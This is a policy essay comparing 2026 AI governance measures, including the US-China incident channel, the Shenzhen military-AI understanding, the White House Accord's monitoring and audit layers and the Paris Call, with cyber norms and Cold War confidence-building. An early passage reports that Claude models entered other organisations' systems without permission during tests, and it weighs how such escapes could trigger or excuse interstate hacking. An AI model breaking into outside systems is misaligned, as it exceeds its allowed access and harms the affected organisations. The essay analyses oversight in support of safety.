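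The White House announced the result on 25 September. According to its fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. They also agreed on a channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" usually means systems far more capable than people, but it is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the channel is not limited to such systems. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still used the term AI.

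The difference in names is probably harmless. The fact sheet's lack of a definition of "incident" matters more. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

The channel would be well suited to incidents in which an AI model reaches outside systems during a test. Several American companies have disclosed such incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic alone reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. If a model broke into a Chinese power company this way, Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American servers and might well mistake it for preparation for war. A quick message from Washington, with the test's records attached,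 could prevent that mistake.

This would require the company to tell its own government quickly, and the government to admit fault before anyone had accused it. A state could also hack a rival on purpose and then use the hotline to report that a model had escaped from a test. That excuse barely existed before AI, and offering it through an official channel would make it look more respectable. Test records would help distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack, but a state with enough time could fake them.

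American officials also put limits on the dialogue from the start. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for regular contact before an emergency forces the two governments to improvise.

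### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been a useful step towards an agreement on capabilities, because both sides would need to accept the same tests.

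The main result Bessent reported afterwards concerned military AI. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The new understanding is broader than the 2024 one, in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

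It is also vaguer. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which are very different thresholds. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is at least formally involved in a decision. A rival would also struggle to detect a breach, since a missile's flight looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target.

Other accounts of the summit add little firm information. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but Bessent described nothing that broad in his interview. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Three days before the two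 men met, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Bessent's remarks after the summit, as Reuters reported them, did not cover the exchange of testing methods or the incident channel. It is unclear whether the channel was working by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

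### The White House Accord

Four days after announcing the dialogue with China, the White House obtained a separate promise from six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has one page of text and one page of signatures. According to Mascellino, it sets out four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether the models hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

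The companies made these promises to the public and to the president, who told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text of the accord leaves open whether the measures might one day become law.

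The accord does not limit what a company may build, so a company can keep every promise in it without exercising restraint in the sense used here. Better monitoring could still make a model safer, and a company that detects a dangerous ability early has the chance to stop.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines to the accord. These cover four of its central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. Each company should have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty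 for missing the deadlines.

The deadline for auditors is more precise than anything in the UN cyber norms, because on 1 January a company will either have an auditor or not. It will be much harder to see whether the auditor does a good job, since the company chooses the firm, pays it, and receives its report. Accountancy had the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning even more from Enron as a consultant. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the accord has no such board.

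It also does little for relations between rival states. The Chinese government has no access to the audits, and the accord places no duties on Chinese companies.

### Two Paris Calls and a UN deadline

France has tried to get governments and companies to sign a common text, first on cyberspace and then on AI. President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. Its nine principles include protecting critical infrastructure and elections, and stopping companies from hacking back at their attackers. About fifty governments signed initially, along with hundreds of companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Facebook. The United States joined three years later, but Russia and China stayed out.

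The principles on state conduct mostly repeated existing UN norms, and the call had no procedure for complaints. Its main novelty was asking companies to make their own promises, since they own most of the networks.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026 with far fewer signers. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) counts six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to provide for outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. These promises are more concrete than most of the 2018 principles, but the text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had backed the earlier call.

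The United States joined the 2018 cyber call in 2021, which shows that a major power that first stays out can join later, usually after a change of government. But AI changes a lot in three years, and the states whose hacking the call was mainly meant to address never joined.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would go beyond anything in the UN's cyber framework. The UN took seventeen years to get from Russia's first resolution on information security to the eleven voluntary norms. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press for the framework against the opposition Kratsios and Trump have already expressed.

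### How a breach would fare

The same four tests that the cyber norms face can be applied to each of these promises.

| Instrument | What the parties promise | Could others see a breach? | Could they tell who was responsible? | Could they agree that it was a breach? | What could they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | To communicate about AI incidents | Only if the incident came to light in some other way | Yes, if they could trace the incident | Hardly, because nobody has defined an incident | Complain or suspend talks |
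| US–China understanding on military AI | To keep humans involved in major military decisions | Rarely, even after an attack | Usually, in open war | Hardly, because "major" and "involved" are vague | Nothing agreed |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | A missing auditor, yes; weak controls, mainly from inside | Yes, the company | Better once the January standards exist | No penalties; Congress could pass a law |
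| Paris Call on AI | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Partly, if companies publish their tests | Yes, the signer | Hardly, because a signer can call testing inappropriate | Criticise the signer |
| Guterres's framework | Nothing yet | Depends on the oversight that states accept | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Depends on the text |

Broken promises are easier to attribute than hacks, because a named government or company has to carry out each promise. Vague wording and the lack of an agreed response to broken promises are larger obstacles, and negotiators could fix both without new technology. The United States and China could start by listing five kinds of incident that each would always report.

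### Who compares AI with cyberspace

The writers who draw lessons for AI from cyber norms mostly have military and intelligence uses in mind. An early example is *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* by Ashley Deeks (2023), a law professor who had worked at the US National Security Council. It is about the AI systems that states use to make national security decisions. Deeks considers the popular analogy with nuclear arms control deeply flawed, and expects the rules for these systems to develop as they did for hostile cyber operations.

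In her view, a global agreement on acceptable uses will be very hard to reach without an international crisis. Small groups of like-minded states will instead develop their tools according to their own values, and much of the work will happen inside individual countries. These states will rely on spying, covert action, sanctions and prosecutions against adversaries who misuse AI.

Events since then fit her forecast fairly well. The Paris Call on AI includes six governments, and the White House Accord is a domestic arrangement. The Shenzhen understanding is a mild exception. It is between the two main rivals and came without an AI crisis, but it is nonbinding and, as far as Bessent's account shows, unwritten.

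*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) looks for lessons from cyber diplomacy for future talks on military AI, including on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Lopez Conte wrote the study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

Some of the eleven norms would carry over to military AI more easily than others. Norm 13(k) protects computer emergency response teams from attack, and states could extend the same protection to teams that respond to AI accidents. Norm 13(j), on reporting software vulnerabilities, would be harder to extend. A state that found a way to confuse a rival's targeting system would want to keep it secret, as the National Security Agency did with EternalBlue.

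Erica Lonergan co-wrote, as Erica Borghard, the studies of cyber escalation and cyber arms control discussed earlier. She argues that the American–Chinese channel is not arms control, because it would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and it has no verification or enforcement. She proposes judging it as a confidence-building measure, by whether it makes accidental escalation less likely.

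This standard is fair, and a channel could meet it without slowing any training runs. Lonergan thinks the two governments have a common interest here, since both worry about AI's role in decisions on nuclear weapons. That shared worry also gives them more reason to be honest with each other than the United States and Russia had in October 2016.

All three deal with how states use AI, where the analogy to cyber norms is closer, and none compares those norms with a cap on frontier training. If Deeks is right that even rules on use will be hard to agree on, limits on development will presumably be harder still, unless the relative ease of observing large training runs makes up for it.

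### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

The best precedent for starting with modest commitments comes from European security in the 1970s and 1980s. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops in advance. The promise was not legally binding, and nobody could check whether countries kept it. In Stockholm in 1986, the same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise in the summer of 1987. That December, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which included the most intrusive inspections they had yet accepted.

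The early promises made at Helsinki had given officials ten years of practice in describing military exercises and arguing over definitions. The Soviet Union might have accepted inspections without those promises, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending. But the practice probably made an agreement quicker to write once a leader wanted one. Similar practice would be very useful in AI if a serious accident suddenly gave governments the shared perception of risk that Lewis considers necessary.

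The voluntary AI commitments could leave behind similar tools. Officials who define an "incident" for a hotline can reuse the definition in a treaty. Auditors who learn to examine a company's training records could later examine a foreign government's, using verification methods that researchers are developing.

The cyber record is a reason not to rely on voluntary commitments and hotlines. States have exchanged contacts and reaffirmed the same norms for more than a decade, but they still have no inspectors, judge or agreed penalty. Weak measures can also take the place of strong ones. A government under pressure to act can point to a hotline, and a company can tell legislators it has already accepted audits.

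After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections or real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members' pollution records improved more slowly than those of non-members. Some companies apparently joined for the reputation and left the effort to others. The White House Accord is stronger in one respect, because it requires outside auditors from the start.

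Which effect matters more depends on how likely the stronger measure was in the first place. Suppose a verified agreement is worth ten times as much as a modest step. The modest step is worth taking unless it lowers the chance of the agreement by more than ten percentage points. If that chance was only 5% to begin with, the step can't do more harm than good.

By this reasoning the hotline with China is worth having, even if it prevents only one dangerous misunderstanding. Neither government was close to accepting inspectors in its data centres, so they gave up almost nothing by setting up a hotline instead. The risk is greater with the White House Accord. California, New York and the European Union have already passed binding rules for AI developers, so a federal law was a realistic alternative, and the accord will have done serious harm if it persuades Congress that none is needed.
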